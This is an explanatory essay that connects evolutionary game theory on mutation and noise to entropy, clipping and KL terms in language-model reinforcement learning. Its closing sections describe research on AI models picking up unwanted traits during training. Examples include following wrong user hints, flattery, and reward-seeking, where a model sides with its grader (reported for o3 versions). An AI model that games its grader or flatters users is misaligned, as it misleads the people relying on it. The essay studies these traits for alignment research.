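s(L) = (1 − 2μ) / (1 + exp(βL)) + μ,

and it makes a switch that would gain it L with probability 1 − s(L). The long-run shares of time follow in four steps:

1. From mutual cooperation (CC), whichever player moves next defects with probability s(A).
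2. From either mixed state (CD or DC), the defector moves next half the time, and it then switches to cooperation with probability 1 − s(A).
3. Moves into and out of CC must balance in the long run, and the two mixed states are equally common by symmetry. The time at CC divided by the time at CD is therefore (1 − s(A))/s(A).
4. By the same reasoning, the time at mutual defection (DD) divided by the time at CD is (1 − s(B))/s(B).

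Without mutation, these ratios are exp(βA) and exp(βB). DD is then exp(β(B − A)) times as common as CC, and as β grows, the share of time the pair spends at DD approaches 1. This is Couto and colleagues' result that vanishing noise selects the risk-dominant equilibrium.

If β is infinite and μ is above zero, s(A) and s(B) both equal μ, so the pair spends half its time at each equilibrium, whatever the sizes of A and B.

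| β | CC, no mutation | DD, no mutation | CC, μ = 0.01 | DD, μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.5% | 85.3% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 99.3% | 37.1% | 61.6% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 99.995% | 49.4% | 49.6% |
| Infinite | Approaches 0 | Approaches 100% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

Stronger selection makes cooperation rarer without mutation and more common with it. At β = 5 without mutation, the pair has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of leaving DD at each step and a 1 in 149 chance of leaving CC. A 1% mutation rate adds roughly the same amount to both chances, so it multiplies the chance of leaving DD by far more. Even a 0.01% mutation rate roughly triples the share of time spent at CC, from 0.67% to 2.1%.

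If both kinds of noise shrink to zero, the optimum reached depends on which shrinks faster. Removing mutation before raising β leads to DD, while the reverse order gives an even split. The two versions of α-Rank can differ in the same way.

In a large population that follows a deterministic learning equation, the two kinds of noise lead to the same outcome. If the population starts from the even mix with strong noise, and the noise then fades slowly, it ends in mutual defection under both even mutation and the entropy term, because cooperation earns −0.5 at the even mix and defection earns 0. The outcomes differ in the two-player process because that process jumps randomly between equilibria.

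### Counting mistakes or weighing them

Economists have studied such jumps since the early 1990s. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, considered a finite population in which successful strategies spread and mutations never stop. They showed that these mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria that can last. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as the noise vanishes.

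When mistakes are uniform, the stable state can be found by counting the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium. In the stag hunt with A = 1 and B = 2, cooperation is the better reply only if more than two thirds of the others cooperate. In a population of 30, it takes about 20 mistakes to move from universal defection to the point where cooperation spreads, but only about 10 to move from universal cooperation to the point where defection spreads. At a mistake rate of 1%, 20 specified mistakes have a probability of 10^−40, and 10 have a probability of 10^−20. Defection is therefore stochastically stable. Two introspective players divide their time equally between the equilibria because one mistake is enough to leave either.

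Logit noise, the economists' name for softmax choice, weighs each mistake by its cost. Sandholm (2006), in *Simple Formulas for Stationary Distributions and Stochastically Stable States*, compares the two kinds with an example from Lawrence Blume. Strategy 0 always pays 1, and strategy 1 pays ax², where x is the share of the population that plays it. With a = 3.5, strategy 1 is better once x exceeds 0.535:

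| | To leave "all 0" | To leave "all 1" | Stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mistakes: share of the population that must err | 53.5% | 46.5% | All 0 |
| Logit noise: sum of payoff losses, per member of the population | 0.356 | 0.523 | All 1 |

Leaving "all 1" takes fewer mistakes, but each one loses more payoff. Uniform mistakes select strategy 1 only if a is above 4, whereas logit noise selects it if a is above 3.

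*Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) shows when the kind of noise doesn't affect which state is selected. It covers large populations with two strategies, where players usually choose the best reply and, as the noise vanishes, never make mistakes that lose more payoff at a higher rate than those that lose less. If payoffs change linearly with the population's mix, as they do when players meet at random, every such rule selects the risk-dominant equilibrium of a coordination game. If payoffs aren't linear, the rules all agree only if the same strategy, for every margin, leads by that margin over at least as large a range of mixes as the other does. In one example, uniform mistakes, logit noise and normally distributed errors in judging payoffs select three different states.

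The limit of vanishing noise can also be a poor guide to small but fixed noise. Sandholm's 2006 paper shows that with logit noise, a large population concentrates where

potential + τ · entropy

is highest. The potential adds up the payoff differences along the way from "all 0" to the current mix. The formula resembles a training objective with an entropy bonus, though no player is trying to maximise it. The entropy comes from the number of ways to arrange the players, which is much larger for a mixed population than for a uniform one.

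In one example, the potential of "all 1" is 0.0415 higher than that of a mix near one half. The mix has about 0.693 more entropy, so "all 1" has the higher sum of potential and τ times entropy only if τ is below 0.0415/0.693, or about 0.06. Uniform mistakes add the same entropy term, with a weight that depends on the mistake rate. Sandholm states that for any positive noise level, there is a game whose stable state changes at that level.

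The order in which the noise vanishes and the population grows can also matter. It does when players copy one another, though Sandholm's 2010 paper proves that it doesn't for noisy best replies. In hawk-dove, where each type does better when rare, a large population of copying players with a fixed mutation rate stays near the mixed equilibrium. If mutation instead becomes rare enough in a population of fixed size, the population spends most of its time as all hawks or all doves, even though neither state is an equilibrium.

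*Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012) removes the conflict by adding, for each strategy, at least one player who never switches from it. Each strategy then always has a player whom others can copy, so the process can reach every state without mutation. Sandholm proves that in games with two strategies, all orders of the limits give the same prediction, which is also the prediction for a large population with a small mutation rate.

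### Mutation rates that depend on the state

All these results assume limits on how the mutation rate varies from one state to another. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, prove that without such limits, some choice of small mutation rates brings the long-run distribution as close as desired to any long-run distribution the process could have without mutation. This includes distributions with all their weight on a single strict equilibrium, so knowing that mutation rates are small is not enough to determine which equilibrium is selected.

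In the two-player stag hunt at infinite β, the ratio of time at CC to time at DD is the mutation rate at DD divided by the mutation rate at CC. If players mutate once in 10,000 moves at CC and once in 100 at DD, they spend 99% of their time cooperating. Shrinking both rates towards zero in the same proportion doesn't change this result.

A population of 30 needs a larger difference between error rates, because it takes 20 mistakes to leave universal defection but only 10 to leave universal cooperation. If players err at a rate of 0.1 where defection is the better reply and 0.001 where cooperation is, the probability of those mistakes is 10^−20 for leaving defection and 10^−30 for leaving cooperation. If the second rate stays equal to the cube of the first as both shrink, cooperation is stochastically stable.

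Softmax noise is a mutation rate that depends on the state, since the probability of a mistake is about exp(−βB) at DD and about exp(−βA) at CC. The theorem does not establish whether this kind of dependence is more reasonable than any other.

van Damme and Weibull (1998), in *Evolution with Mutations Driven by Control Costs*, reply that mistake rates should come from the players' own incentives. In their model, a player can reduce its chance of a mistake at some cost. The risk-dominant equilibrium then wins in coordination games with two players and two strategies, as it does with uniform mistakes. In the stag hunt, a mistake at DD loses 2 and a mistake at CC loses 1, so players take more care at DD.

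In one version of this model, an entropy function describes the effort of avoiding mistakes. *Large Deviations and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, I* (Sandholm and Staudigl, 2014) notes that the player's best choice is then the logit rule. An entropy bonus can thus represent that effort.

*Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that van Damme and Weibull's result comes from players attending to payoff losses when they choose their mutation rates, not from control costs. This limits the reply to Bergin and Lipman, because a risk-dominant equilibrium may still not be selected if players mutate more often near it for reasons other than payoff losses.

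Designers of learning programs can choose that reason. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study players who hold beliefs about one another's policies and respond with entropy-regularised best replies. After each round of play, some players test their beliefs against what they observed, and draw new ones if the test fails. A player whose belief passes may still draw a new one to explore. The probability of this is ξ^f(V), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1, V is the value that the player expects to earn, and f is an increasing function, so players who expect to earn more explore less.

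As ξ and the testing errors go to zero, the players spend almost all their time near equilibria that maximise the lowest f(V) among the players. The entropy term smooths the replies, and the exploration rule determines which equilibrium lasts. In the stag hunt, this kind of exploration rule would favour mutual cooperation, which gives each player a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Softmax noise favours mutual defection, and uniform mutation favours neither.

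Wang and Wu apply their theorem to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough and can monitor one another accurately, suitable learning settings make every stochastically stable outcome collusive, and each firm earns more than it would in the ordinary competitive equilibrium. If the firms are also identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly, even though no firm's program is designed to maximise joint profit.

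## What entropy, temperature and KL terms do in language-model training

Researchers have tested entropy terms in language models mainly on problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics. This training is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The entropy they report is calculated from the model's probabilities for the next word fragment at each point in an answer, then averaged over the answer and then over many answers (*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, 2026).

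### Entropy falls while accuracy rises

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families using three algorithms, including GRPO, without a KL penalty. In every case entropy dropped almost immediately and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in accuracy.

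A simple formula fits these curves:

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are positive constants. At H = 0 it gives an accuracy of b − a, which is a ceiling, because the model has no entropy left to lose. The formula also agrees with the two percentages. If a model starts with an entropy of 0.3, losing 73% of it brings 76% of the gain available before entropy reaches zero. *No Free Lunch* (2025) likewise reports that accuracy rises as entropy falls in this kind of training.

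Selection alone can produce the fall. If an answer's probability p follows the replicator equation, with reward r as its fitness, entropy changes at the rate

dH/dt = −Cov(ln p, r),

where Cov is the covariance, under the policy, between an answer's log probability and its reward. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this formula for natural policy gradient. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives a version for plain gradient, which has the answer's probability times its advantage in place of r.

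Suppose a model gives one answer with 80% probability and another with 20%. If only the common answer earns a reward of 1, the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its reward is 0.22, and entropy falls. If only the rare answer earns it, the covariance is −0.22, and entropy rises until the two answers are equally likely. A long, steady fall in entropy therefore suggests that training mostly rewards what the model already tends to write.

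### Clipping also lowers entropy

Rewards aren't the only cause of falling entropy. GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one step can move the policy. In a typical setting, training stops pushing a fragment's probability further once it has changed by 20%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that even with random rewards, which favour no answer over any other, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The paper also reports that entropy and validation performance can rise together, and warns against treating a fall in entropy as a sign of better performance. So the formula of Cui and colleagues probably describes one family of training recipes rather than a general trade-off between entropy and accuracy.

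The paper also proves that, without clipping, the change in entropy depends on how uneven the initial policy is. For example, suppose there are two possible answers and a coin toss decides whether each draw has an advantage of +1 or −1. A small plain gradient step then lowers expected entropy if the leading answer's probability is below about 82%, and raises it if it is above that. In the Wright–Fisher model, by contrast, drift always lowers expected diversity.

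The lower clipping limit increases entropy and the upper limit decreases it, according to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Both limits matter mainly for rare fragments, because a step that barely changes a share of 90% can change a share of 1% by a fifth. For a fragment with a 1% share, the upper limit prevents a rise above 1.2% even if the fragment led to a right answer, and the lower limit prevents a fall below 0.8% if it led to a wrong one.

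*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that entropy is affected by the clipping threshold, the variety of the training data, and the use of answers from an older version of the policy. It also finds that tokens with positive advantages contribute most to entropy collapse, and that models whose entropy collapses more have less accurate confidence in their answers.

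### Entropy bonuses fail in both directions

Cui and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, an entropy bonus, at several sizes. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, while 0.01 raised it so much that the model's choices became close to random. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy.

The covariance formula gives one reason why a fixed coefficient is hard to choose. Under natural policy gradient, the bonus raises entropy at a rate of τ times the variance of ln p, so entropy holds steady when

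τ = Cov(ln p, r) / Var(ln p).

In the example with a right and a wrong answer, this requires τ = 0.72 when the right answer has a probability of 80%, and τ = 0.22 when it has a probability of 99%. The coefficient that stops the fall therefore depends on the policy, which changes throughout training.

Han Shen gave another reason in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025). Entropy bonuses work well in robotics and games, but a language model has an enormous number of possible outputs and very few good ones. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 fragments moves 0.1% of its probability at every step from a sensible fragment to an even spread over the whole vocabulary. Its average entropy rises by only 0.02, but an answer of 1,000 fragments now has a 63% chance of containing at least one random fragment. As with the million bad actions, the bonus rewards the model for spreading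 probability over options that have no value.

An entropy explosion can also reinforce itself. If the text becomes so incoherent that every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's advantages are all zero, and only an entropy bonus applied outside the advantages still updates the policy. The bonus raises entropy further, which makes a right answer even less likely.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes both failures in a small project run on one or a few graphics processors. The project's search agent, a model that answers questions with the help of a search engine, went through five logged versions. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the second and third. In the fourth, raising the upper clipping limit was not enough by itself. In the fifth, which used a method called Clip-Cov, entropy rose and fell by smaller and smaller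 amounts.

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) argues that most earlier work guarded only against entropy collapse. When entropy is too high, noise swamps the gradients and training can no longer credit the choices that earned the reward. A useful method would have to keep entropy from going either too low or too high.

### What the substitutes change

The most common substitute for an entropy bonus is Clip-Higher, part of the GRPO variant DAPO. It raises the upper clipping limit but keeps the lower one unchanged, which *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists as 0.2. With an upper limit of 0.28, a fragment with a 1% probability could rise to 1.28% in one update instead of 1.2%. This strengthens selection for rare fragments that led to a reward, but it adds no new variation, because a fragment must appear in a sampled answer before training can reinforce it.

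*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* favours Clip-Higher over an entropy bonus for RLVR. The paper attributes most of the benefit of training to the minority of tokens where the model is most uncertain, such as the word that begins a new line of argument. An ordinary entropy bonus also rewards uncertainty elsewhere, such as in the middle of a number or formula. However, *Quantile Advantage Estimation* finds that Clip-Higher prevents collapse but does not stop performance from stalling later.

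Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which act on the few fragments that contribute most to the covariance between log probability and advantage. Clip-Cov leaves some of these fragments out of the update. KL-Cov penalises changes in their probability relative to the policy that generated the current batch of answers. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* lists a KL-Cov setting of 0.02% of fragments with a penalty weight of 1. Both methods weaken selection where it removes entropy fastest. Neither changes the long-run objective much, since KL-Cov's reference is always the latest policy.

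*Recipe*, part of the documentation for the training library verl, reports that the better results averaged 2.0 percentage points above GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points above for a 32-billion-parameter model. On the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the larger model gained 15.0 and 14.6 points. These gains are large for methods that affect so few fragments, and they suggest that slowing selection on the right fragments can improve accuracy more than rewarding entropy on all of them.

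A KL penalty towards the starting model changes the objective. In tests by Cui and colleagues, it kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy. Resetting the reference model to the current policy, as DeepSeek-AI did every 400 steps, makes the penalty act more like a limit on how fast the policy changes. Suppose the starting model gives a right answer a probability of 10%, the penalty weight is 0.5, and right and wrong answers earn rewards of 1 and 0. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the optimum multiplies the odds on the right answer by e², or about 7.4. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the probability of the right answer rises from 10% to 45%, then to 86% and 98%. Selection without the penalty passes through the same policies, so with resets the penalty slows selection but causes no lasting bias.

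Raising the sampling temperature adds variation but can make long texts incoherent. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* that a higher temperature adds randomness independently at every token, so small departures accumulate. If the model has at least a 1% chance of leaving its usual path at each token, it has less than a 0.7% chance of staying on that path for 500 tokens. Lowering the temperature during training limits the incoherence but also reduces the variation.

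Xu and colleagues instead let a smaller model from the same family write practice solutions. On AIME problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved more problems than an 8-billion-parameter one when each had 32 or more attempts, although the larger model was better with a single attempt. They take this as evidence that smaller models use more varied strategies. The small model writes most or all of the solutions early in training, and the large model gradually takes over. With a 1.7-billion-parameter explorer, an 8-billion-parameter model gained 8.8% on AIME 2024 compared with ordinary GRPO. The closest biological parallel to this source of variation is migration, because the new solutions come from another working model rather than from random changes.

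Some methods adjust the entropy term during training. Shen's algorithm computes entropy over a smaller set of plausible fragments and changes the coefficient automatically, and *SCOPE-RL* also aims to keep entropy at a chosen level. These methods still change the objective, but the weight on the entropy term responds to the policy. A reward for distinct answers, such as Hwang and Hwang's bonus, also changes the objective, with the advantage that it targets differences in final answers rather than in wording.

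| Measure | How it acts |
|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, fixed or adaptive | Changed objective |
| Clip-Higher | Stronger selection for rare fragments that led to reward |
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | Weaker selection on a few fragments |
| KL penalty with a fixed reference | Changed objective |
| KL penalty with resets | Slower selection |
| Higher sampling temperature | New variation, much of it incoherent in long texts |
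| Reward for distinct answers | Changed objective |
| Solutions from a smaller model | New variation |

### High entropy doesn't guarantee diversity

All the results above treat entropy per fragment as a measure of variety, but it measures variety only loosely. If entropy averaged only 0.07 per fragment, an answer of 1,000 fragments would still have a total entropy of 70, the same as an even choice among 2.5 × 10^30 texts. Nearly all of those texts could use the same method and reach the same result. A bonus for entropy per fragment can therefore raise entropy just by encouraging paraphrase.

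Entropy can't fall at all in the image models that Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*. These are flow models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps. At each step during training, the network predicts the average next image and the program adds bell-curve noise whose size follows a fixed schedule. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width, and training changes only its centre, so the entropy of each step stays constant throughout training.

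Training with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for these models, still reduced diversity. The images for a given prompt looked better but much more alike, with similar faces and poses in portraits and similar furniture in living rooms. The training had moved the centres towards one kind of high-scoring image. An entropy bonus on the steps would have had no effect at any coefficient, because their entropy is constant and so has zero gradient.

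Tan and colleagues instead measure entropy on the features that an image-recognition network extracts, and call it perceptual entropy. It fell as diversity fell, and its relation to reward had the same form as in language models, R = −a · exp(H) + b. Adding perceptual entropy to the reward improved the balance between quality and diversity on two image models, FLUX.dev and SD3.5-M. This remedy again changes the objective, and it works because perceptual entropy distinguishes images that people would call different. Mutation raises the same difficulty, because variation spread evenly over pixels or word fragments is not spread evenly over ideas.

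### Where mutation sits in the Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, offers another way to classify these terms. It describes how the average level of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

Here s is a parent's trait score, ω is its number of offspring relative to the average, Δs is its offspring's score minus its own, and E is an average over the parents. The first term is selection and the second is transmission.

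Suppose half of a population has a trait, and its carriers leave 1.2 offspring for every 0.8 that the others leave. Selection then raises the trait's share from 50% to 60%. If 1% of the carriers' offspring lose the trait by mutation, the share falls by 0.6 percentage points. This loss belongs to the transmission term, which is zero when copying is free of errors, as *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) notes. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes mutation and selection as balanced when the selection and transmission terms cancel.

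*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a language model. The population consists of prompt-answer pairs, and ω is a pair's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the trait is flattery, a flattering answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. A text's score doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it, so Δs is zero and the transmission term disappears. Transmission matters only for traits inside the network, because training can change how the network represents a concept in the same text.

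The equation has no separate place for an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Both change the probabilities of answers, so their effects enter through ω and count as selection. Under natural policy gradient with learning rate η, entropy weight τ and KL weight λ, the change in a fixed trait is

ΔT = η [Cov(r, s) − τ Cov(ln p, s) − λ Cov(ln(p/p_ref), s)],

where p_ref is the answer's probability under the reference policy. The entropy part raises any trait that occurs mainly in rare answers, whether or not the trait is desirable. If two answers earn equal rewards and the flattering one has a share of 10%, the bonus increases flattery at a rate of 0.198ητ per step. At a share of 90%, it reduces flattery at the same rate. The KL part reduces traits that have spread since the reference, and restores those that have declined.

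Whether this rules out the mutation reading depends on how one does the accounting. Suppose a leak takes a fraction μ of all probability and spreads it evenly over the answers. The trait then changes by μ times the difference between its unweighted average over all answers and its current level. If each answer counts as a member of the population, this change is part of the covariance, and so of selection. If the leaked probability counts as the altered offspring of the answers that lost it, the same change belongs to transmission. In biology, parentage determines which accounting is right, but a language model's answers have no parents.

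The ambiguity ends when an answer has zero probability. Soubki and colleagues assume that a training step never gives probability to an answer that had none, which rules out literal mutation into an absent answer. An entropy term always meets this assumption. *PRICE-RL*, a method for designing biological sequences, gives transmission a larger role. It splits each update into a selection part, which reweights variants the policy already supports, and a transmission part, which moves the policy into new regions of sequence space. A controller adjusts the balance between them.

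### Traits that spread without a reward

Selection can make a trait more common even if the reward doesn't measure it, as long as the trait tends to occur in answers that get high rewards. Soubki and colleagues call this effect "trait hitchhiking". They first tested it on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. The reward depended on a hidden quality, and the researchers varied how common a separate trait was among high-quality answers. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative, although the reward function was the same in every case. When no answer had the trait, selection could not change its frequency.

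They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from a supposed user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right during training, and afterwards measured how far a wrong hint changed the model's choice:

| Hints that were right in training | Effect of wrong hints after 100 updates |
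|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | Near zero |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model followed almost every wrong hint |

With four options, following a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing. When the hint was right 50% of the time, following it beat guessing, and the habit became dominant. A model that always follows such hints is right only half the time, so the hitchhiking trait also limited the reward the model could earn. The Price equation's estimate of the change, averaged over three runs, was within 0.033 of the measured value in every condition.

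A further test tracked 15 features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base while it trained on school mathematics with a small KL penalty. The researchers trained only the layers above the one they measured, to keep the transmission term at zero. The equation's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes. The estimates use the actual change in each answer's probability, so they include the effect of the KL penalty but do not show how large that effect was.

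The equation is an identity, so this accuracy is not very surprising. It attributes a past change to its sources but, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, can't forecast the next change without further assumptions. It is useful because it shows that a correct reward doesn't prevent unwanted traits from spreading. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking such traits throughout training and suggest subtracting a penalty for a known bad trait from the reward. That penalty would act directly on the trait, unlike an entropy bonus, which acts on whatever is rare.

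### Forecasting which traits will spread

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) goes further by using a replicator equation to make forecasts. The model's developers measured how common each behaviour was after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. These frequencies only partly predicted behaviour after reinforcement learning, because some behaviours became far more or less common during training. Adding each behaviour's advantage under the reward improved the forecasts.

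Their equation follows in three steps:

1. A behaviour with share π and average advantage Ā gains a log-weight of κη · π · Ā per batch, where κη is a learning constant.
2. If the behaviour's reward is higher than that of the alternatives by g, its advantage is g(1 − π) and theirs is −gπ.
3. The behaviour therefore gains κηgπ(1 − π) and the alternatives lose the same amount, so its log-odds grow at a rate of 2κηgπ(1 − π).

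The developers fit the learning constant to a single run and used it to predict the gains in reward from training on different principles. The equation also accurately predicted how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. It has no term for mutation, entropy or a KL penalty, so modelling selection on existing behaviours was enough to make useful predictions.

The equation also implies that rare behaviours spread very slowly at first. With 1/(2κηg) as the unit of time, a favoured behaviour takes 13 units to grow from 10% to half of all answers, 108 units from 1%, and 1,013 from 0.1%. Any term that raises a rare behaviour's share early in training can therefore greatly change the result of a fixed-length run. An entropy bonus could do this for an unwanted behaviour as easily as for a useful one.

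Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a framework with a similar aim, Trait Selection Decomposition, on 3 December 2026. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments about misaligned traits quantitatively. The paper's opening summary covers training pressures in general, without singling out entropy or KL terms. If the framework counts everything that changes the probabilities of answers as a pressure, it would include these terms, as the Price equation does.

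One of its predictions concerns reward-seeking, in which a model tries to please whatever grades it instead of doing the intended task. For a fixed amount of computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even when it starts out very rare. Variety here means variety of tasks, not entropy of the policy. A general strategy gains a little in every environment, whereas a narrow trick earns reward in only one.

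The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in July 2026 that later versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, sided with their grader more than earlier versions did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so the failed replication doesn't refute the prediction.

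*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues on theoretical grounds that developers should focus more on what a model tries during training, because only motivations that show up in sampled answers can be rewarded. If a model solves problems only by seeking reward, training has no honest alternative to reinforce. An entropy bonus is poorly targeted for this purpose, since it rewards a rare motive and a rare choice of words equally. Example solutions that show the desired motive would supply the missing variation more directly.
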